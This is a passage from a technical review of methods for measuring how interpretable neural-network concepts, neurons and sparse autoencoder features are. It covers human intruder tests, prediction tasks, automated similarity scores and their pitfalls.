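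CRAFT's test also had no hand-labelled concepts for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from muddled concepts and how much from difficult trials. CRAFT's sub-concepts would look excellent if people had found only 75% of same-class intruders among hand-labelled concepts, but mediocre if they had found 97%. Fel and colleagues also found that CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's decisions better than ACE did, so the raw intruder scores are not a reliable way to rank the two methods.

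### Three later studies

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) followed ACE's test fairly closely. Its method finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most and ranks them by their effect on the classifier's prediction. It then clusters the images that score highest on a direction, in case the direction mixes several patterns. One direction for "police van" responded to police graphics and tyres but also to dogs' chests, and clustering split it into separate concepts for the police logo and dog fur. Like ACE, the method removes outliers and very small clusters before anyone sees the results.

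In a study by Graziani and colleagues, thirty people answered ten questions. Each question showed four images from one concept and one from another, all masked except for the regions that activated the concept most. Participants found 88% of the intruders. The intruder was drawn at random from other concepts, so it probably came from a different class in most trials, which would make it easier to find than the intruders in CRAFT. Participants also named concepts and then said whether they agreed with names that others had given. Agreement was above 91% for every question, but accepting a plausible label is much easier than arriving at the same one independently.

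De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested a different kind of classifier. Theirs learns a small set of concepts during training, without labels, and has to base each prediction on which of them are present. They compared it with an earlier model of this type, BotCL. Seventy-two people answered 18 questions each, half about each model, across three tasks:

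- In the intruder task, they looked for the odd one out among five images.
- In the selection task, they saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth from several options. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts.
- In the naming task, they described a group of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

The new model did better on all three tasks. Its largest advantages in accuracy were 25% for finding intruders and 64% for selecting the missing image, though typical differences were smaller. People also agreed more on what to name its concepts. It makes sense that the models would differ more on selection, because people need some idea of what a group is about to choose a new member, but they can spot an intruder even when the group has no theme, as the "unionist" trial showed with topics.

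The scoring may have widened the gap. De Santis and colleagues let people answer "None" if they couldn't decide, but counted that answer as wrong. On a five-image question with no visible theme, people who must guess will score about 20%, while people who answer "None" will score zero. The option therefore lowers the scores of muddled concepts and barely affects those of clear ones. The resulting scores may better reflect what people understood, but the usual correction for guessing is too harsh for them.

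*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), which introduced BotCL, has no intruder score. Instead, 20 participants per concept picked phrases from a fixed list to describe the highlighted regions, or chose "None of them".

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, applied the intruder test to text again, using passages instead of single words. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. During training, a language model summarises each concept from its strongest examples, and another marks the words in new examples that fit the summary. The classifier is penalised when those marks differ from the words it associates with the concept. This pushes it towards concepts that a language model can describe, so human raters were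 needed to show that people would find them clearer too.

Sun and colleagues showed raters four passages, one of which was an intruder, with the relevant words highlighted. They recruited 42 people through the survey platform Prolific, and three of them answered each question. They tested every concept from four methods on seven datasets, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues tested 15 of the many concepts in their 100 classes. ECO-Concept scored highest on all seven datasets, from 70% to 90%. The other three methods scored from 35% to 85%.

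Some of those wins are very narrow. The published percentages fit a total of 60 answers per method and dataset, from 20 concepts with three answers each. On a dataset of real and fake news from Twitter, ECO-Concept's 86.7% would be 52 correct answers, and the 85% scored by the next two methods would be 51. It also won by one answer on citations from scientific papers. Its lead on beer reviews, 45 correct answers to 38, is more persuasive, and so is its record of never coming second.

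### The results side by side

The last column of this table corrects for guessing. It has no entry for De Santis and colleagues because they reported differences between models and allowed people to answer "None".

| Study | Options | Source of the intruder | Raters | Correct | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, discovered concepts | 6 images | Unspecified | 30 | 99% | 0.99 |
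| Ghorbani and colleagues, hand-labelled concepts | 6 images | Unspecified | 30 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Fel and colleagues, concepts | 5 crops | Another concept, same class | 73 | 61–70% | 0.51–0.63 |
| Fel and colleagues, sub-concepts | 5 crops | Another concept, same class | 73 | 67–75% | 0.59–0.69 |
| Graziani and colleagues | 5 masked images | Another concept, at random | 30 | 88% | 0.85 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 5 images, or "None" | Outside the concept | 72 | Up to 25% above BotCL | – |
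| Sun and colleagues, ECO-Concept | 4 passages | Outside the concept | 42 | 70–90% | 0.60–0.87 |

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that differences between rows in the table may mean little. One method they tested, ProtoTEx, scored 75% on news articles and 35% on scientific citations. The task, the number of options and the pool of raters were the same, so changing the texts alone moved the score by 40 points, more than the difference between the best and worst image results in the table.

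Comparisons within one study are much safer, because every method is tested on the same task. *ConEx* (2026) compares ACE with two other methods in this way. Its 58 participants see a test image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class. Each participant judges concepts from all three methods, so no method benefits from a sharper group of raters. Using candidates from the same class also makes it unlikely that every method will score close to 100%. The study's weak point is its small sample, with only 15 examples from five classes across all three methods.

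## Intruder tests of sparse autoencoder features

ACE returns at most 25 concepts for a class, few enough for people to look at every one. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have one language model describe each feature and another test the description. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still treat this as the standard method. Paulo and Belrose wanted to replace it because a bad score can mean either that the feature has no pattern or that it has a clear one that the first model described badly.

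### Grading a feature by its description

In a test called simulation, a scoring model reads a feature's description, such as "units of measurement", and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and score the descriptions. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that some neurons might represent concepts for which people have no words.

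*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) proposed two simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model reads unmarked passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked words fit the description. It should accept "five **milligrams**" and reject "made **patients** drowsy". With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, either test costs less than $700 per 100,000 features, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

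The same feature can get very different scores depending on its description. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature that fires most strongly on text about food, often leftovers. A description based on its strongest activations scored 0.89 on detection. When the describing model was instead given examples from the feature's whole activation range, it produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. For a feature that fires on "buffer", and more weakly on "buff" and "Buffy", examples from the whole range gave the better description, which scored 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the one based on the strongest activations. A researcher who always chose examples the same way would therefore have undervalued one of these features.

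van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter overall. They scored features repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the describing model or the wording of the description. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, which is bad news for anyone comparing SAEs across papers.

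However, their results support only part of Paulo and Belrose's diagnosis. Features' detection scores stayed fairly consistent when the describing model changed, with a reliability of 0.75 in one network and 0.85 in another (1 is perfect). When only the random draw of examples changed, reliability fell to 0.18 and 0.07. An intruder test also draws examples from a collection of text, so removing the description does not remove this large source of instability. Using new examples in every trial and averaging over many trials should reduce it.

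### A definition that needs no description

Paulo and Belrose's definition requires only that people can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if no one can describe the difference. Their July 2025 preprint also required a person to understand the feature's meaning intuitively and use that understanding to tell the examples apart. Dropping that requirement makes the definition easier to test, but it also means that people can meet the definition by telling the examples apart in some other way.

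The best argument for the definition is that people recognise many patterns they can't define. Someone can pick out a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is distinctive about it, but the handwriting still has a pattern. People may find it even harder to describe the patterns they recognise in neural networks, which have no need to divide up the world as human languages do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite an experiment in which four leading chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players. If a test had required a short description in existing words, researchers might have dismissed those concepts as noise.

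The definition also separates improvements in descriptions from improvements in SAE features. If future language models write better descriptions, description-based scores may rise for every SAE even though the features haven't changed.

Critics can reply that a pattern isn't much use if nobody can state it. An engineer needs a description to tell a colleague what a feature tracks, or to work out whether it will fire on an unfamiliar kind of input. A description also makes an interpretation testable, because people can derive predictions from it that may turn out to be false. Jedryszek and Crook tested such predictions for the 17 protein features that passed their intruder test, using descriptions produced in a separate step. For example, a feature described as "fires on zinc-coordination residues" (residues are the amino acids in a protein chain) should fire unusually often at sites that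 biologists have labelled as zinc-binding. Every claim about which amino acids a feature preferred held up, but claims about the biological context held up in only 11 of the 16 cases that they could test.

Those five failures can support either side. Without the descriptions, there would have been no claim about context to test. But as Jedryszek and Crook point out, a failed prediction counts against the description and doesn't show that the feature is uninterpretable. Paulo and Belrose want to preserve that distinction.

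Hewitt and colleagues discuss a blunter version of the objection: "We can't understand what we can't describe." They accept that it may be possible to describe any concept, though perhaps only at cumbersome length, and propose inventing new words for the concepts that machines use. They concede a good deal to the critics here, since a new word also lets people discuss the concept. Having words for something does not guarantee understanding it, however. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that turns a network's activations into English sentences, and argues that such a sentence can identify an internal state without describing what the state does.

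The objection seems right about what people need in order to use a feature, but a feature without a description may still have a pattern. It therefore makes sense to test for a pattern first and try to describe it afterwards, as Jedryszek and Crook did. *Xetrieval* (2026), a study of the features behind document search, does both at once by asking a judge model to find the intruder and explain why it doesn't fit. The choice has a known right answer, and the explanation can serve as a first draft of a description.

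### The trials

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, 32 of which could fire on any token. Trials had the same form as the measurement example in the first section, with passages of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Earlier tests of topics and word embeddings used single words, but here the raters needed to see the context because many SAE features fire on several tokens in a passage, sometimes on a whole phrase.

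Requiring the intruder to activate other features excludes few passages, because some features activate on nearly every token. The requirement ensures that the intruder is ordinary text that the SAE responds to, but not that the intruder resembles the exemplars.

Paulo and Belrose put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired. In the intruder, they bracketed randomly chosen tokens, matching the average number bracketed in the activating passages, rounded down. Matching the number removes the most obvious clue, but others may remain. If a feature fires on whole phrases, its bracketed tokens are adjacent while the random ones are scattered, so a rater could find the intruder from the pattern of brackets alone. Jedryszek and Crook's position-only rule, described earlier, would be a good check for this.

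Paulo and Belrose served as the human raters themselves. The judge model handled each trial independently, but a person who has just worked out that a feature responds to units of measurement will find the next trial for that feature easier. The two raters therefore randomized the order of the trials so that the same feature rarely came up several times in a row.

### Two thirds of the intruders found

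The human raters picked the intruder correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They were tested on 105 features, about 26 from each layer. Their accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Differences this large are very unlikely to come from luck, even with only 10 to 20 human trials per feature, so some features in these SAEs are much easier to recognise than others. If raters had a 64% chance of success on every feature, only about 5% of features would score above 80% in 15 trials, and fewer than 1% would score below 30%.

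Paulo and Belrose conclude that people don't need an explicit description to decide whether a feature should fire on a passage, since seeing other examples is enough. Their result supports this, because the raters never received a description. But it doesn't show that any feature has a meaning people can't put into words, because a rater who sees "grams", "metres" and "miles" will probably think "units of measurement" before choosing. Evidence for such meanings would have to come from features for which raters reliably find the intruder but can't write a description that works.

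Nor does a good score require a feature to have just one meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose the two are equally common and the intruder is about something else:

- In one trial in eight, all four exemplars share a subject and the intruder is obvious.
- In three trials in eight, there are two exemplars of each kind, and the intruder is still the only passage without a partner.
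- In the remaining half, three exemplars share a subject and the fourth looks as out of place as the intruder, so the rater has to guess between two passages.

An attentive rater would score 75% (1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4), well above the average for real features. This high score is correct under Paulo and Belrose's definition, because a person who knows both subjects can tell when the feature fires. But anyone who uses the score to estimate how often features have a single meaning will get too high a number.

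### Replacing the judge with a similarity score

A judge model can do far more trials than a person, but Paulo and Belrose found that only a powerful model gives meaningful scores, and using one on a large SAE takes a lot of compute. They therefore tried example embedding scoring, which takes less compute. An embedding model, which can be quite small, turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages get similar vectors. If a feature's activating passages share a theme, their vectors should be closer to one another than to those of other passages.

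The method takes *N* activating passages with vectors **e**ᵢ⁺ and *N* non-activating ones with vectors **e**ᵢ⁻. It then takes one more passage of each kind as a query, with vectors **q**₊ and **q**₋, and calculates

Δ₊ = (1/*N*) [Σᵢ cos(**q**₊, **e**ᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ cos(**q**₊, **e**ᵢ⁻)]

Δ₋ = (1/*N*) [Σᵢ cos(**q**₋, **e**ᵢ⁻) − Σᵢ cos(**q**₋, **e**ᵢ⁺)]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each Δ shows how much closer a query is to its own kind than to the other. If the activating query has an average similarity of 0.70 to the activating passages and 0.55 to the others, Δ₊ is 0.15. Repeating this with many sets of passages gives the feature's score, an AUROC. This is the probability that a random activating query looks more like the activating passages, relative to the non-activating ones, than a random non-activating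 query does. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Ready-made embedding models did badly at this. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the models compared whole passages because they couldn't interpret the angle brackets. For example, a recipe that mentions grams and a report that mentions metres of pipe have little in common apart from the marked words.

They therefore fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter model, using about 300 features from a different network. For each feature, they made 100 sets, each with nine activating passages, nine non-activating passages, and one query of each kind. Training increased the similarity between a query and a passage of the same kind, relative to the other passages in the batch. The correlation between the embedding scores and the human intruder scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78.

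The training features all had to score above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the embedding model learned from features that a language model could already describe. It may underrate features that people recognise but can't put into words, which the new definition was supposed to include.

### Why detection gives different answers

Paulo and Belrose compared all of these scores on the same features:

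| Score | Correlation with human intruder score | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Intruder test with a judge model | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Detection | 0.48 | – |
| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.60 |

With about 105 features, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.84, which is too wide to rank the top three. Detection is clearly lower, with an interval of about 0.32 to 0.62.

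Fuzzing's high correlation with the human raters weakens the argument against descriptions. Fuzzing depends on a written description, so bad descriptions can't have distorted its ranking very much. Van der Ben and colleagues, however, found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, even a rewording of the description. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature, which may have averaged out some of that noise, but the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

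Detection may differ from fuzzing and both versions of the intruder test mainly because they mark the words to look at and it doesn't. Descriptions can't be the main reason, because fuzzing uses them too. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This **is** needed because". Its description, which mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Almost any passage contains such a verb, so the description doesn't help much in deciding which passages activate the feature. An intruder trial with "is" marked in four passages and "pipe" marked in the fifth would be easy.

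The effect of fine-tuning fits this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the embedding model compared whole passages, and its scores were closer to the detection scores than to the human raters' scores. After fine-tuning on marked examples, its scores were closer to the human raters' scores. Detection scores also agreed least with the judge model's intruder scores in two other networks, with agreement of 0.67 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.55 in Pythia-160M. Running the intruder test without marks would test the explanation more directly.

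If the marks are responsible, detection's low correlation is not necessarily a fault. The marks come from the feature's own activations, and a new passage has none. A person may see that four marked words belong together but be unable to predict from unmarked text whether the feature will fire, so passing the intruder test is easier than doing what Paulo and Belrose's definition describes.

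## The case for asking people to predict a unit's response

A rival to Paulo and Belrose's view is that people understand a unit only if they can predict its response to an input they haven't seen. This standard is attractive because it can expose wrong ideas about the unit. For example, someone who thinks the feature for units of measurement responds to quantities in general will do well on most intruder trials, but will wrongly expect the feature to fire on "forty soldiers".

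The idea comes from research on explaining a model's decisions. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a task called forward simulation, in which people receive an input and an explanation and guess what the model will do. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), scores explanations in much the same way:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

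Subtracting the accuracy people reach without seeing a unit's exemplars removes what they could have guessed anyway. If they predict 75% of responses correctly after seeing the exemplars and 60% without seeing them, the exemplars contributed 15 percentage points.

### Choosing between two new images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced-choice prediction task to apply forward simulation to units inside a network. To build a trial for one channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they ranked ImageNet photographs by how strongly each activated the channel. The participant saw nine photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking. The participant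 picked the one they expected to activate the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Borowski and colleagues mainly wanted to test synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to increase the channel's activation. Many researchers relied on such images to interpret networks, as Olah and colleagues did with their neuron for cats and cars. The study included natural photographs only for comparison, but they worked better. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with natural references, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to 50% with none. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap between natural and synthetic references, 91% against 72%.

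The two new images were also natural, which might seem to give natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair for learning how a network behaves on natural inputs, which is what people mostly want to know.

A correct answer may not show that the participant knows what the unit detects. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, the photographs that most strongly activate a feather-detecting channel will probably show birds. A participant who concludes that the channel detects birds will still get nearly every trial right, because the new image that activates it is probably a bird too. Prediction exposes a wrong idea only if some trials include an image for which the wrong idea and the right one lead to different predictions, such as a photograph of a feather duster. Borowski and colleagues took the new images from the extremes of the ranking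 to see how well people could possibly do, so such images were presumably rare. They also looked through individual channels themselves, and write that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

### Nine networks and 767 units

In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to test whether image networks were becoming easier to understand as they grew. One reason to expect this was that a larger network has more neurons, so it has less need to pack several patterns into each one. Another was that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on more of the same cues.

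Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Most of the networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were first trained on 400 million images from the web. The researchers drew about 85 units at random from each network, picking a layer first and then a unit within it.

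Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk began with at least five practice trials. Each then did 40 real trials, each on a different unit, mixed with five catch trials whose answers were fairly obvious. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded anyone who missed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and each type of reference image, which gave about 30 answers per unit.

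Of the 133,310 answers collected, only 76,000 passed every check. Some of the rest failed only because the worker had taken part before, but most came from people who seemed careless or confused. Excluding those answers makes sense because we can't learn anything about the unit from a bored worker's guesses, but it means the scores describe what attentive people can do.

With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, a *k* of about 0.6. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, even though the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. People did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and they did slightly worse on the two most modern designs. More training data didn't help either. Natural photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network tested with both.

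The networks' averages were similar, but individual units varied much more in how clear they were. The 80% figure depended on the extreme query images, and people did far worse when the queries activated the unit less strongly.

This study is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about scale. The largest vision model in 2023 already had 22 billion parameters, but Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't test it because its weights weren't public. They also tested only channels and neurons, and many researchers have since turned to SAE features. The answers they collected were still useful to others, because they published them as a dataset for developing automatic scores. They estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human raters would cost about $25,000.

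### Image similarity in place of raters

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used that dataset to test a simple program in place of the participant. The program compares each of the two new images with the nine strongly activating references and picks the image that is most similar to any one of them. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and compares their activations in several layers.

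They checked whether the program made the same choices as people for units in one network, ResNet-50. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) reached 0.71 in the early layers, but agreement was worse in later layers. This result is modest, and it makes sense that a measure of visual resemblance would work best for the simple patterns that early layers detect.

The program also got every trial right for many units, so its accuracy couldn't rank them. Klindt and colleagues therefore did much of their analysis with a different score, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most strongly. This score measures coherence, since it doesn't require predicting the unit's response to a new image.

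Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, returned to prediction with a better measure of similarity. DreamSim also compares images through trained networks, but its developers fine-tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike. Much as in Paulo and Belrose's embedding score for text, the program takes each new image's average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the strongly activating new image and Δ₋ for the other. The probability that the program gives to the right answer is

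*p* = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half. Suppose the strongly activating image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other image has 0.4 to both. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is 0, so *p* is above one half and the program favours the right answer. The average of *p* over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

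This score matches people's results closely. The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Even a perfect predictor would reach about 0.82 on single units, because each human score rests on only about 30 answers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted only one number, α, to the human data, and they used 5% of the units to do it, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the agreement.

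They also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 participants on them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data, because they made the predictions before testing the participants.

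Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The study of nine networks had found no clear relationship for natural images. Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units with scores near chance. In a small exploratory comparison, SAE features scored no better overall than the original units.

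Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also followed one network through training. Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple patterns such as colours and shapes, then replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a very crude detector can score highly, and the score may fall as the network improves.

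The success of image similarity suggests that the forced-choice task may measure only coherence. DreamSim uses only the pictures, and people may well do the same, judging which picture looks more like the others. The instructions in the 2023 study encouraged this by asking workers to match images to references, without asking how a network would respond.

A defender of the task could reply that understanding a visual unit means noticing the specific way in which the images that activate it are alike, which seems correct in principle. But when the two new images come from opposite ends of the ranking, people can usually choose correctly from a general resemblance.

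### Scoring the exemplars directly

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, dropped the new images altogether. An existing vision model turns each of a unit's *n* exemplars into a vector **v**ᵢ, and the unit's clarity is the average similarity over all pairs:

clarity = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{*j*≠*i*} cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ)

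In studies with more than 200 crowd workers, clarity and two related scores had correlations above 0.74 with the workers' judgements. But the workers were judging how clear a group of images was, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.80 for prediction.

In another of these studies, participants saw three groups of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and tried to pick the odd group out. Even after the researchers removed everyone who scored below 55%, the remaining participants were right 85.6% of the time, compared with more than 97% when the choice was based on the similarity of the groups' vectors. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may be more reliable than people, though they note that crowd workers often hurry.

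A score meant to estimate what people can understand is flawed if it detects themes better than people do, because it could give credit for a theme that no human rater would notice. It also wouldn't measure how well people can predict a unit's responses to other inputs, which may differ between two units with equally similar exemplars.

### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept human raters but asked them to point to what activates a feature or describe it in words, instead of choosing between two images. A participant choosing between two images can find the right one by ruling out the other, and a control experiment by Colin and colleagues showed that people do better than chance even when the strongly activating references carry almost no information.

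They compared six vision transformer networks. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All four are about the same size as ViT-B.

Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on each network, with 7,680 features for most of them. They used the same 559 ImageNet images for every network to make the comparison fair, each image from a different broad category. For each image, they tested the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on top of the network, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. The tested features are therefore ones the classifier relies on, rather than a random sample.

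The rater first studies a feature through a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature fires. In the first task, the rater sees a new photograph and clicks where they expect the feature to fire.

A simple score would be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one on the new photograph's heatmap. Call this share *p*. Some features fire in one small spot and others across half the image, so Colin and colleagues adjust *p* to make features comparable. They find the heatmap's average value and the share of pixels at or below it, *p*_μ. The score is then

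*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*p*_μ if *p* < *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ)/(1 − *p*_μ) otherwise.

The coldest pixels score close to 0, a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and the hottest scores 1. If 80% of pixels are below average, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1/0.2), or 0.75.

Random clicks won't always average 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues describe as chance. If *p*_μ is 0.8, 80% of random clicks fall on the colder 80% of pixels and score 0.25 on average. The other 20% score 0.75 on average, so the overall mean is 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on features that fire in a small spot than on features that fire more evenly. This probably doesn't explain why some networks did better, since those with more concentrated features had higher scores.

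In the second task, the rater writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they cut out the hottest part of each of the nine photographs and use CLIP, which compares text with images, to measure how well the description fits these crops. Descriptions paired with crops from the wrong feature average 0.19. To score agreement, they use a language model to turn different people's descriptions of the same feature into vectors, then measure how similar the vectors are.

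The study recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks. The table gives the median scores for clicks, plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

| Network | Training | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
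| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Their plausibility scores were 8% to 24% lower than ViT-B's when measured from 0.19, where the scores start, so the gaps are larger than they look in the raw scores. Raters were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them worst and agreed least about what they were, which is a good reason to test people instead of asking for their impressions.

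Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on three vision tasks, so the result doesn't show that better networks are necessarily harder to understand. With only six networks, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. Click scores were much higher for networks whose features fired in smaller areas, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. The test used images from ImageNet categories, which may also have helped the two supervised networks because they had learned from class labels.

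### What the new scores take on trust

In a forced-choice trial, the right answer is the image that activates the unit more, which the researcher has recorded directly from the network. There is no such recorded answer for a click, so Colin and colleagues treated heatmaps made with RISE as the truth about where the feature fires. RISE hides random parts of an image and estimates which parts matter to the feature.

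They checked this assumption by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. Every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, ahead of all four foundation models, but its lead over the best two shrank, from 6.4 points to 1.4 over DINOv3 and from 6.3 to 1.6 over CLIP. DINOv3 and CLIP also overtook the smaller supervised network. Part of the drop may have occurred because raters had studied RISE heatmaps before clicking, so they could have learned that method's quirks along with the feature.

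Pointing also tests only part of prediction. The feature always matters in the new photograph, so the rater has to decide where it fires but not whether it does. A person could perfectly locate a feature for dogs' noses in photographs of dogs without knowing whether it also fires on wolves.

The plausibility score depends on a separate model that compares text with images. The version of CLIP used for scoring was also one of the networks under test, so the scores could have been biased in its favour. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with six other models. ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models every time, and SigLIP always scored lowest, even when a version of SigLIP did the scoring. Using whole photographs instead of crops made little difference.

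These checks address the biases of particular judges, but all the judges reward a description for fitting the pictures. If a feature responds to feathers and all nine crops show birds' wings, "a bird's wing" will score well. To find out whether the description is correct, someone would have to use it to predict the feature's response to a new image. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable way yet exists to check free-form descriptions directly against these networks.

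## The case that coherent examples say too little about a network

Intruder tests and prediction tests both measure what people can do with a set of examples. Researchers usually want to make claims about the network itself, for example that it has learned to recognise units of measurement and uses them to predict the next word. Sceptics think even a perfect score is weak evidence for such a claim.

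The feature whose exemplars all mention a unit of measurement may fire on something quite different in text that nobody searched. A network that had learned nothing might have produced an equally tidy feature, because words like "grams" recur in the text it reads. Or the network may detect units without using that information. An intruder test could give the same high score in all three cases. Some evidence supports each possibility, though most of it comes from studies that graded concepts in other ways.

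### One neuron, three themes

BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and a set of online novels. They then picked neurons at random and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

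Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each of three text collections. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with dates and reported events such as an air battle and a plan for a football stadium. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear interpretation that failed on the other two.

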